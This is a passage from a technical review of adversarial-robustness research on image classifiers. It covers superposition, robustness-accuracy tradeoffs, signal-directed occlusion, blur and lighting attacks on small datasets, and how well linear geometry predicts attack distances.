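Random directions gave a cosine of about zero. The agreement between the formula and PGD is not very surprising, because for a linear network the formula is the exact gradient of the difference between two scores. The cosine may have fallen short of 1 because PGD used the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of several rival classes.

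Their interventions on the bottleneck are better evidence that interference causes the errors. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each budget succeeded. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding hidden dimensions. When they forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

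Interference may also explain why attacks transfer. Rotating the hidden space changes all the weights but none of the inner products, so the best attack stays the same. Training arranges features to limit interference between those that are often active together, so correlations in the data can force separately trained networks into similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues tested 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. Attacks transferred 5% of the time with independent features, 33% when features were active in pairs, and 98% when a cyclic pattern linked all the classes.

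In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks that each compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them through ReLUs. They varied the sparsity of the training data because sparser data leads to more superposition. A one-step gradient attack, with a length equal to 10% of the average input's length, did more damage as superposition increased, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity. In the models they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

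The attack maximised reconstruction error, so these results don't measure the misclassification rate. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it, because the attack can exploit fewer ReLUs when fewer features are active. They take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause them. That claim is consistent with the earlier linear examples, in which a classifier with no bottleneck was vulnerable because of its noise weights.

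### Classifiers of any shape

An adversary also affects a learner with unlimited data and complete freedom to shape the decision boundary. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundary that minimises robust error at budget ε with the one that minimises standard error. Within any bounded region, the distance between them is at most of order ε if the optimal boundary is smooth and √ε if it may have corners. "Distance" here means the greatest distance from a point in either class region of one classifier to the other classifier's region for that class. The best earlier bound, of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, is too weak to be useful when d is large. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 and d = 100 it gives 0.96, while the new bounds give 0.01 and 0.1.

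A calculation in two dimensions shows where the square root comes from. An attack with a small budget ε adds errors in a thin strip along the boundary, so it raises the error by roughly ε times the boundary's length. Cutting off a corner of size r shortens the boundary by about r, which reduces the error added by the attack by about εr. It also misclassifies an area of order r², where the class densities differ by an amount of order r, so it raises the error without an attack by about r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

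The theorem bounds the position of the boundary, not the error rate, but for a smooth boundary this bound also gives an estimate of the loss of accuracy. The two classifiers disagree on a layer about ε thick, where the class densities also differ by about ε, so standard error increases by order ε² in any bounded region. The inputs still at risk are those near the true boundary, so the remaining vulnerability is in the signal direction.

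These rates describe small budgets. In the Gaussian example with μ = (1, 0.05) and variances 1 and 0.01, the angle between the most robust rule and the most accurate one is 0.2° at ε = 0.001, 2.6° at ε = 0.01, and 69° at ε = 0.3. The theorem also requires that the inputs have positive density everywhere and that the difference between the class densities grow at least linearly with distance from the boundary. The toy distribution does not meet these conditions because it has a gap between the classes. A finite-sample version of the theorem needs about ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10 that is at least 10¹⁵, so the bound does not apply to the damage from signal-directed training when there are fewer samples than dimensions.

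### Alignment with individual training points

Walker and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the training points are so sparse that a network can fit each one separately. They call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training input x, the gradients of all the class scores are multiples of x. A linear classifier can meet this condition only if all the training inputs lie on one line, but a ReLU network can use a different linear piece for each input.

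Near x, suppose the score of class j is J_j·x + b_j. By the several-class distance formula, a rival c overtakes the correct class y on this linear piece at a distance of

( (J_y − J_c)·x + b_y − b_c ) / ‖J_y − J_c‖₂.

The first term is at most ‖x‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when J_y − J_c points along x. Walker and colleagues also require |b_y − b_c| to be at most λ‖J_y − J_c‖₂, so the distance is at most ‖x‖₂ + λ. This requirement excludes the constant classifier, whose prediction no attack can change. They prove that the normal-aligned classifier that minimises the training loss under a limit on the size of its gradients and offsets is maximally robust in this sense.

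Robustness depends on the offsets as well as alignment. The paper includes a normal-aligned network for unit-length inputs with one neuron per training point. If a point has an inner product of 0.9 with its nearest neighbour, moving the input by 0.05 can switch off the point's neuron, although the bound for that linear piece is at least 1.95. The theorem applies to the linear piece at each training point, not to robust error on new inputs. On the toy distribution with d = 1,000 and r = 12, a weight vector parallel to one training input has a cosine of only 0.19 with the signal, and the rest of the vector is that input's noise.

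The argument identifies a cause of vulnerability similar to the off-subspace weights of Melamed and colleagues. A gradient component orthogonal to x has no effect on the output at x, so ordinary training provides no feedback that would remove it, but an adversary can still use it. Penalising gradient size shrinks such components.

Walker and colleagues tested alignment on tabular data with recursive feature machines, kernel classifiers that learn which combinations of inputs matter. Starting these from the covariance of the data instead of the identity matrix raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.38. The share of correctly classified test inputs that PGD flipped fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%. If we treat these averages as coming from one data set, measured robust error fell from about 76% to 74%. The new starting point may also have changed things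 other than alignment.

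## Image experiments with masks, motion blur and lighting

On the toy distribution, training against a signal-directed attack raises robust error whenever there are fewer samples than dimensions. Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images, using attacks that damage the object to be recognised. They found it in all three data sets when the training set was small. In the two where they varied the amount of training data, adversarial training helped once there was enough data.

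### Why these attacks count as signal-directed

The blur and lighting experiments use Waterbirds, a data set in which each image is a bird pasted onto a randomly chosen background of forest, bamboo, ocean or lake. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as albatrosses, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. Because the background is random, it gives no information about the label. The bird therefore corresponds to the signal coordinate of the toy distribution, and the background to the noise coordinates. Blurring or relighting only the bird weakens the signal in the training images without changing the noise.

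Blur fits this description best, since it erases the bird's fine detail. The lighting attack is directed at the bird, but it leaves the outline and markings intact except where pixels reach black or white, and it isn't clear that overall brightness separates waterbirds from landbirds. A mask can be placed anywhere, including on the background, and Clarysse and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may cover the signal only when the search for the worst position is exact.

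Nobody knows the signal direction for a photograph, so the argument relies on how the attacked images look. The attacks visibly damage the object, but a person can still recognise it, even with a blur of size 20, when the experiments go no higher than 15. This supports the claim that the attacks are label-preserving, but it doesn't show that they are signal-directed, because an invisible l-infinity perturbation also leaves the object recognisable. The paper doesn't report whether separately trained, accurate networks fail under the same masks or lighting levels. They should if each attack resembles the attack on the ground truth, so this comparison would be a partial check.

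### Design

| | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 256 × 256 | 32 × 32 | 200 × 200, after cropping |
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Main classifier | ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet18 | Logistic regression |
| Attack | Blur up to size 15, or a brightness shift of up to 0.3 | 2 × 2 black mask | Square black mask |
| Small training sets | 20 images and up | Class-balanced subsets, such as 500 images | 300 images |

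ResNet18 and ResNet50 are standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers. For each experiment, Clarysse and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training) that gave the lowest robust error on held-out images. They used the same criterion for standard training. All the Waterbirds networks fitted their training sets perfectly, as the classifier in the theorem does.

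The lighting and blur searches, like the mask search, were coarser during training than at test time. They covered 33 lighting levels and only even blur sizes. The smallest even size is 2, so adversarial training included no unblurred bird images, which may have slightly increased the network's standard error.

### Birds in poor light and in motion

Under the lighting attack, adversarial training raised robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. Even the smallest training set in this comparison gave a standard error below 10% after standard training, so the increase was not simply due to the networks failing to learn the task. With few images, robust error also rose steadily with the training budget, as the theorem predicts.

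Early stopping did not remove the effect. With 20 training images, Clarysse and colleagues stopped each network at the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. The average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. They say the gap was smaller than without early stopping but give no spread for the two averages, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 4.4-point difference is. Someone with only 20 labelled bird images would also have no held-out set for choosing when to stop.

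The effect was weaker under motion blur. Adversarial training raised robust error slightly with 20 images and already helped with 50.

With 20 images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly for both attacks but raised standard error by more. This matches the second worked case for the toy distribution, where the classes are close together. With more images, susceptibility fell by more than standard error rose.

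The theorem predicts the harm but not how few training samples are needed to end it. A Waterbirds image has 196,608 colour values, and ResNet50 reduces them to 2,048 features before its final linear layer. In a linear model with either number of dimensions, adversarial training would still do harm at 200 samples. Pretraining may be one reason the harm ends sooner in ResNet50. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so the network starts with useful features and may have far fewer noise directions to fit. A network can also learn to rely on a bird's outline instead of its brightness, whereas the toy distribution has only one useful coordinate. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

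Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in the lighting experiment with two other image networks, VGG19 and DenseNet121, so the result does not depend on one architecture. Both networks were also pretrained, however, so the Waterbirds results provide little evidence about networks trained on 20 images alone.

As a control, they trained a pretrained ResNet34 on Waterbirds against norm-bounded attacks and evaluated it with AutoAttack. Training against an l2 budget of 0.2 raised standard error but lowered robust error, even with 20 images. This supports the view that the harm is specific to attacks on the object. The l-infinity result is less informative because standard training already had a robust error of 100% at a budget of 2/255, so adversarial training could not have done worse.

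### Masks on small subsets of CIFAR-10

Clarysse and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with random cropping and horizontal flips. Adversarial training against 2 × 2 masks gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets and a lower one on large subsets. They plot this crossover but don't state in the text where it occurs. They also trained four other networks on 500 images (50 per class). Each entry below gives the error after standard training, then after adversarial training.

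| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Robust error rose for all four networks, by between 2 and 8 points. The paper's explanation, that standard error rises by more than susceptibility falls, fits only two of them. For ResNet34 and VGG11, susceptibility fell by 10 and 9 points while standard error rose by 8. Robust error rose anyway because boundary error, taken as robust error minus standard error, fell by only 6 points for ResNet34 and stayed at 15% for VGG11. (With 961 mask positions to choose from, having to place a mask somewhere hardly affects this subtraction.)

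These results are weaker evidence than the Waterbirds ones for two reasons. First, the networks misclassify at least 40% of images before any attack. Second, the ResNet18 experiments used three runs per subset size, all on the same subset, so their spread reflects the random starting weights and training, not the choice of images. The table gives no spread, and the 2-point increase for ResNet34 might not appear with a different sample of 500 images.

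Tuning is a larger concern. The standard networks, including ResNet18, used a weight decay of 0.01 to 0.03, while the adversarially trained ones used 0.0001, 100 to 300 times weaker. All five adversarially trained networks also used a learning rate of 0.015, while the settings for standard training varied by network. The search may have been coarse, or adversarial training may have received less tuning. Donhauser and colleagues found that a penalty on the weights can itself lower robust error, so part of the gap may come from the difference in weight decay. Training both ways at every weight decay on a common grid would show whether it does. The Waterbirds lighting experiments avoid this problem because they used the same learning rate and weight decay throughout.

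### Hand gestures and a visible weight vector

Of the three experiments, the gesture experiment is closest to the theorem because its classifier is linear. The near-infrared images show either a pointing index finger or an L shape made with the index finger and thumb. Each image has 40,000 pixels after cropping, so there are far more dimensions than training images. The 300 training images come from ten people, and the 200 test images come from ten others.

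The hand is bright and the background is dark. Blacking out a dark pixel hardly changes the score, so nearly all of the mask's effect comes from the hand pixels it covers. This mask is therefore a better example of a signal-directed attack than a mask on a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the background can be as bright as the object.

Robust error rose with the size of the mask used in training. Clarysse and colleagues also plotted the weight vectors after standard training and after training with masks of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 pixels. The adversarially trained vectors had noticeably more weight on the background. The attack removes whatever the most important square contributes to the margin, so adversarial training favours spreading the weight over many squares, including ones where faint background patterns happen to separate the training images. On the toy distribution, it shifts weight from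 signal to noise in the same way.

The test set has only 200 images, though. If they were independent, the standard deviation of a measured error rate could be as large as 3.5 percentage points. Images of the same person look alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The paper describes only one split of the people into training and test groups, and no repetitions.

### Why a better search made training worse

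In experiments with masks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, Clarysse and colleagues varied K, the number of candidate positions that the search tries for each training image. As K increased, susceptibility fell but standard error rose by more, so robust error went up. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest attack one can compute. The advice is meant to avoid catastrophic overfitting, in which networks trained against a weak attack resist only that attack and fail against stronger ones, as sometimes happens.

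They had expected this from the linear theory. A search with few candidates often misses the most damaging square and leaves more of the object visible, which acts like a smaller training budget. In the first worked case for the toy distribution, an exact attack with a training budget of 4 leads to a robust error of 18.5%. If a poor search removed only half as much signal from each training input, the same formula would give 3.7%, which is still worse than the 0.4% from standard training.

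A poor search also produces more varied masks, which could be another explanation, because covering random parts of training images is a common way to reduce overfitting. A comparison with randomly placed masks would help to tell the two explanations apart. The test also covers only one network and one sample size, and a stronger search might still help with the full data set.

Certified training makes a network provably robust by training it against a set larger than the adversary can reach. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compares one such method with adversarial training on points from concentric spheres. Certified training had higher error, and the gap grew as the classes got closer, reaching 30 percentage points in standard error and 35 in robust error. As in the mask experiments, an overly strong training adversary caused the harm.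 The reason differs, because the certified method guards against perturbations that the adversary cannot make, whereas a more exact mask search finds only allowed ones.

### Later work on patches and occlusion

A brief search for work since April 2022 found no independent replication of the small-sample results for masks, blur or lighting, and no experiment that contradicts them. The search may have missed such work, especially from 2025 or 2026.

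Two related studies report that training against adversarial patches, which are patterns covering part of an image, improves robustness. *IPG* (2025) trained an object detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with patches in half of the training images. Accuracy on clean images fell, but the detector became more robust to the patches and to general occlusion. In *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on traffic signs, adversarially trained detectors resisted every patch attack fairly well, including patches optimised for a single sign. *REAP* describes this result as surprising and calls for more research before anyone relies on it. Both results are consistent with Clarysse and colleagues, who also found that adversarial training helps when there is enough data.

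*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) bears on their suggestion that training attacks should not remove much class information. Its method protects the meaningful parts of each image during adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images improved, and robust accuracy stayed the same or rose, with the largest gains against weak attacks. But the suggestion concerns small training sets, and this result does not test it on those.

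The closest thing to contrary evidence comes from *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022), which notes that adversarial training can improve standard accuracy when data are limited. In the experiments with masks, blur and lighting, it made standard accuracy worse. That paper is not about occlusion, and the exact results of Taheri and colleagues show the same benefit for l-infinity training at intermediate sample ratios. When data are scarce, the effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy may therefore depend on how much of the signal the attack removes.

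## How well linear geometry predicts attacks on image classifiers

A linear classifier's weight vector determines the distance from any input to the decision boundary and the direction of the worst attack. An image network has no such vector, and its boundary can curve. The boundary may still be nearly flat over the short distances that small attacks cover, in which case the linear formulas would be roughly right. The network experiments below date from 2016 to 2022 and use older architectures, so their results may not hold for current vision models.

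### Attacks in a random subspace

A random perturbation typically moves a linear classifier's score only about 1/√d times as far as the worst l2 perturbation of the same length. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this to an adversary with partial control, who must stay inside a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the best direction within it. Only the part of w inside the subspace helps this adversary. If P projects onto the subspace, Pw has a typical length of √(m/d)·‖w‖₂, so

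distance within the subspace = |w·x| / ‖Pw‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) × ordinary l2 distance.

An adversary confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted one.

For a network, the formula can fail if the boundary bends too much. Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from either side and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the worst point. When m is large, their theorem requires κr to be at most about 0.2m/d, where r is the distance from the image to the boundary. The ratio m/d appears because the adversary has to travel r√(d/m), mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance t, the boundary bends by about κt²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d.

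To meet this strict requirement, the balls need a radius of at least 500r when m = d/100, and more than 750,000r for a single random line through a photograph with 150,000 colour values. Nobody can measure κ over the whole boundary of a deep network, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the distance formula directly. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace and searched for the shortest successful perturbation, first inside the subspace and then in the whole space. They divided the subspace length by the whole-space length, then divided the result by √(d/m), which should give about 1 if the formula holds.

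The table shows their results at m = d/100, as means and standard deviations over images. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the values for a linear classifier with two classes.

| Network and data | Subspace dimensions | Measured ratio | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | about 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | about 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
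| VGG-F, ImageNet | about 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | about 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

Even a linear classifier does not give exactly 1 in a small subspace, because the length of Pw varies between subspaces. This variation is enough to explain the wide scatter for MNIST. The other three networks needed perturbations 4% to 8% longer than a linear classifier would. Either a boundary that curves away from the image or a slightly less effective search inside a subspace could cause this. In either case, the √(d/m) rule is accurate to within about 10%.

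The table doesn't cover m = 1 (purely random noise), where the curvature requirement is strictest. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show only one example, in which the noise needed to fool VGG-F is plainly visible. They also plot two-dimensional slices of the boundary near a few images. The boundary is almost flat in these slices, except where the regions of three classes meet.

A less formal test restricted the adversary to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random positions and sizes. This subspace had 1/228 as many dimensions as the full image space, so the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times the unrestricted length. One combination of words caused a misclassification and was invisible in the image. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the subspace is not fully random, but the result suggests that an adversary needs very little control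 over an image.

### Predicting distance from errors in noise

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an image at distance D from a flat boundary, the classifier errs at the rate p = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for D gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to examine whether adversarial examples are closer than one should expect. Under the formula, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. A typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image at that σ has length 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. A network with a small error rate in noise can therefore have very close adversarial examples without any strange pockets in its boundary.

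To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used PGD to find the nearest error, which should be 2.33σ away if the boundary is flat. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either normally or on noisy images, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the linear prediction.

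The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted from its error rate in noise. Training on noisy images mainly raised the noise level a network could withstand, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error. With a flat boundary, these two quantities can only rise in proportion, so the difference between the training methods must come from curvature or from the attack. PGD may miss the nearest error, and the search stopped at a distance of 1, so some of the extra distance for the adversarially trained network could be a failure of the search.

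The results for single images vary more. For one CIFAR-10 image with an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, the formula gives a distance of 0.115 (the paper prints 0.081), and PGD found an error at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula therefore gives a distance of 0.246 to that class, and PGD found an image classified as a poodle at 0.189. When PGD was allowed to target any class, it found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with that class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have been classified as indris, but the paper doesn't give that rate. Predicting the distance to the nearest error requires the error rate over all wrong classes combined.

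Linear theory also explains why training on noise should help against attacks. Adding noise with variance σ² to Gaussian classes changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + σ²I, so the most accurate rule for the noisy data is (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ. This is Kumano's most robust rule for an l2 attack when τ = σ². In the earlier example with μ = (1, 0.05), the robust rule for a budget of 0.3 has τ = 0.42, so training on noise with a standard deviation of 0.65 would produce the same classifier.

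### How much a curved boundary can help

Curvature can put the nearest error much farther away than the linear formula predicts. Suppose a network correctly classifies every point within 5.54 of a CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies every point outside that ball. Noise with σ = 0.1 then causes an error about half the time. From that error rate, the linear formula would put the boundary at the image itself, although the nearest error is 5.54 away.

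The noisy copies of this image are still close to errors, because nearly all of them lie near the surface of the ball. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that this is unavoidable. For any classifier with an error rate p below one half in the noise, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no classifier with the same error rate in noise can have a larger median distance.

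This qualifies the view that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. A curved boundary can't give noisy images a larger median distance than a linear one does unless it also lowers the error rate in noise. For a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the network can misclassify at most 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

Ford and colleagues compared five networks against this limit, running PGD for 200 steps on each of 1,000 noisy copies per image. The distances to the errors they found were already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness on noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. However, the limit doesn't apply to the original images, on which robust error is normally measured.

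### Attacks on chosen components of an image

Distance tests measure how far away the boundary is but not which features the attack uses. Tanner and colleagues examined those features with linear classifiers on real images. They replaced pixels with principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. For CIFAR-10, they kept 2,500 components and separated cars (class 1) from trucks (class 9). For FashionMNIST, they kept 500 components and separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes.

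After standard training, each component was scored by how much it contributed to the average margin under attack. Components above a cutoff were labelled robust and the rest non-robust. The adversary was then restricted to one group at a time.

| Components under attack | CIFAR-10 error | FashionMNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.97% |
| All | 26.45% | 6.32% |
| Robust only | 22.30% | 4.51% |
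| Non-robust only | 26.45% | 5.78% |

Attacking the robust components of CIFAR-10 changed the error by 0.05 percentage points, which is one image if the test set was the usual 2,000 images of cars and trucks. Attacking the non-robust components raised the error as much as attacking all the components.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand so that the non-robust components would account for most of the boundary error. The table shows that such a division exists, but not that the score could be used to find it on new data. A stricter test would set the cutoff on one set of images and measure the errors on another.

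The restricted attacks may also have been too weak. This version of the paper gives the perturbation as −yεPw/‖w‖₂, where P here keeps only the components the adversary may change. Its length is ε‖Pw‖₂/‖w‖₂, so a restricted adversary doesn't use the full budget ε. If the allowed components hold a quarter of the squared length of w, this attack lowers the margin by a quarter as much as the unrestricted attack does, while the best restricted attack would lower it by half as much.

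The FashionMNIST results suggest that the experiment used this formula. The two restricted attacks add 0.54 and 1.81 points to the error, which sum to exactly the 2.35 points that the full attack adds. If the error grows in proportion to the drop in margin, an adversary who used the whole budget on the robust components would add about 1.1 points instead of 0.54. The non-robust components would still matter more, but by a smaller factor.

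Tanner and colleagues then trained against attacks on the non-robust components and tried three ways of dividing the defence among those components. A defence proportional to each component's variance hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where the robust error was 26.30%. On FashionMNIST it reduced the robust error to 5.48%. The shrinkage formula from the high-dimensional theory explains the weak effect. If the defence strength Δ is proportional to the variance ψ and the ridge penalty is small, every defended weight shrinks by the same factor, so the low-variance components keep their share of the weight within the defended group.

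An even defence and one inversely proportional to the variance shrink the low-variance components more. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with these defences reduced the standard error to 19.40% and 20.40% respectively. On FashionMNIST, the standard error was between 3.88% and 3.91% for all three defences. The amount of data may explain the difference. If Tanner and colleagues used the full training sets, CIFAR-10 had 4 training images per component and FashionMNIST had 120. In the exact results of Taheri and colleagues, a little adversarial training likewise lowers the standard error only at intermediate sample ratios.

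Real images are not Gaussian, so these results support the linear theory even when its assumption about the data doesn't hold. They don't test its assumption that the classifier is linear, because the classifiers here are all linear.

### Attacks that stay near realistic images

Melamed and colleagues found that networks can keep random weights in directions where the data never vary. If these directions matter in practice, attacks restricted to realistic images should be much less effective. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial image task that is highly nonlinear but has a known true boundary. They approximated training on unlimited data, so a lack of samples could not explain the remaining errors.

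Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult, but adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the adversary to the data manifold, the curved surface that contains the task's possible images, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The adversarial errors that remained in both cases were mostly near the true boundary.

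The linear theory predicts this pattern. A classifier that puts weight on directions in which the data does not vary is vulnerable even far from the true boundary, and an adversary who cannot use those directions loses that advantage. Adding noise gives the data some variance in every direction, so training penalises the unneeded weight. The vulnerability that remains affects even a perfect classifier, on inputs that a small perturbation can move across the true boundary.

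However, restricting an attack to a manifold also reduces the number of dimensions available to the adversary. By the √(d/m) rule, restricting the attack to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would weaken it tenfold. Some of the 90% reduction could therefore come from having fewer dimensions rather than from which directions remain. Comparing the manifold attack with an attack in a random subspace of the same dimension would separate the two effects.

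### Training with budgets that erase the image

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a case in which linear classifiers and image networks behave differently. The linear classifiers learn to separate two Gaussian classes, with means μ and −μ, under l-infinity adversarial training. The training budget is larger than μ, so the adversary can move an average input across zero, the best boundary between the classes. The classifiers still become accurate on unperturbed inputs.

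In one dimension, with μ = σ = 1, accuracy was 84.12% without adversarial training and 84.06% with adversarial training at a budget of 20. The best possible accuracy is 84.13%. In 100 dimensions, adversarial training with budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 led to perfect test accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. But when Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 127/255 or 255/255, the network's accuracy never rose above 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

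The linear result comes from how gradient descent behaves near zero. With the linear loss used in the proof, the average adversarial loss for one weight θ is −θμ + ε|θ|. For ε > μ, it is smallest at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores the input. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η never settles there. When θ is positive, an average step lowers it by η(ε − μ), and when θ is negative, an average step raises it by η(ε + μ). The downward steps are smaller, so the weight spends more time above zero. Balancing the two gives

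share of steps with θ > 0 = (1 + μ/ε)/2.

In one dimension with μ = 1, the weight is positive 83% of the time for a budget of 1.5 and 52.5% of the time for a budget of 20. Any positive weight gives the best possible accuracy because only its sign matters. The 84.06% accuracy at a budget of 20 therefore depended partly on when training stopped. Stopping at a step with a negative weight would have given about 16%. In 100 dimensions, the weights act like a vote. At a budget of 10, each is positive only 55% of the time, yet average accuracy was 80% to 90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses. With the hinge loss, which does not reward margins beyond 1, accuracy swung between 0% and 100%.

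(Hayes also claims that every weight vector with all positive entries is as accurate as the best rule. This is true in one dimension, but not in general. With μ = (1, 1) and σ = 1, weights close to (1, 0) have an error of nearly 16%, compared with 8% for equal weights.)

The network's failure is also easy to explain, because an adversary with a budget of half the brightness range can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No network can identify the original class from the grey image, so with ten equally common classes the average cross-entropy under attack is at least log 10, about 2.30. A network reaches this minimum by giving every class a probability of 10% for every image. With a budget of 127/255, the adversary can reduce any difference between images to at most one brightness level per pixel, since it can turn black into level 127 and white into level 128.

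The exact solution in both settings is therefore a classifier that ignores its input, but the training algorithm behaves differently near this solution. Hayes's results are a good reason not to infer a network's standard accuracy from a linear model trained with a very large budget. Hayes doesn't test the formula for the drop in margin, so the results aren't evidence against it. The formula gives the 100-dimensional classifier with equal weights a robust error of almost 100% at a budget of 1.5, even though its standard error is practically zero.

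### When a perturbation changes the class

Large budgets also complicate evaluation. Ford and colleagues, like many others, assume that a perturbed image keeps its original label. At a budget of 255/255 this is false, because the adversary can replace any image with any other. At 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, whether the assumption holds depends on the image. An object that differs from its background by at most 16 brightness levels can disappear, because the adversary can darken the lighter of the two by up to 8 levels and brighten the darker by up to 8.

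If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the adversary can change both into the image halfway between them, so any classifier fails on at least one of the two. Most pairs of photographs differ by far more than this, but a perturbation may still change the correct label, because it may only need to alter the few details that people use to tell two classes apart. Researchers have to test this by showing people the perturbed images and asking what they see.

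Perturbations that change an image's true class can distort the reported robust error in both directions. Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 images reports 300 robust errors, and people agree with the network's new prediction on 30 of those perturbed images. The network is not wrong on these 30, but the evaluator can't just subtract them, because another perturbation within the budget might fool the network without changing the class. The label-preserving robust error is therefore between 27% and 30%. If a new search finds such perturbations for 20 of the 30 images, the error is at least 29%.

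The evaluation can also miss errors. For some of the 700 images that survived the attack, an allowed perturbation may change the class people see but not the network's prediction. Ordinary robust error counts these as successes because the prediction still matches the original label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer a definition that uses the perturbed image's true label, which counts them as errors. Training a network to resist larger perturbations can worsen this problem, because the network learns to keep its prediction even when the class has changed.

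As networks become more robust, perturbations that change an image's true class can account for a larger share of the reported errors. Suppose that for 3% of test images, every perturbation that flips the prediction also changes the true class. These images make up at most 6% of the errors if a network's robust error is 50%, and at most 30% if it is 10%. Small differences between two very robust networks may then reflect how they treat ambiguous images.

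To deal with this, Tanner and colleagues proposed in an earlier version of their paper to measure the label-preserving robust error, which they called the *class-preserving* error. Computing it requires the ground truth. Kindermans and Staats could locate the true boundary because they designed the task, but for photographs the only ground truth is human judgement.
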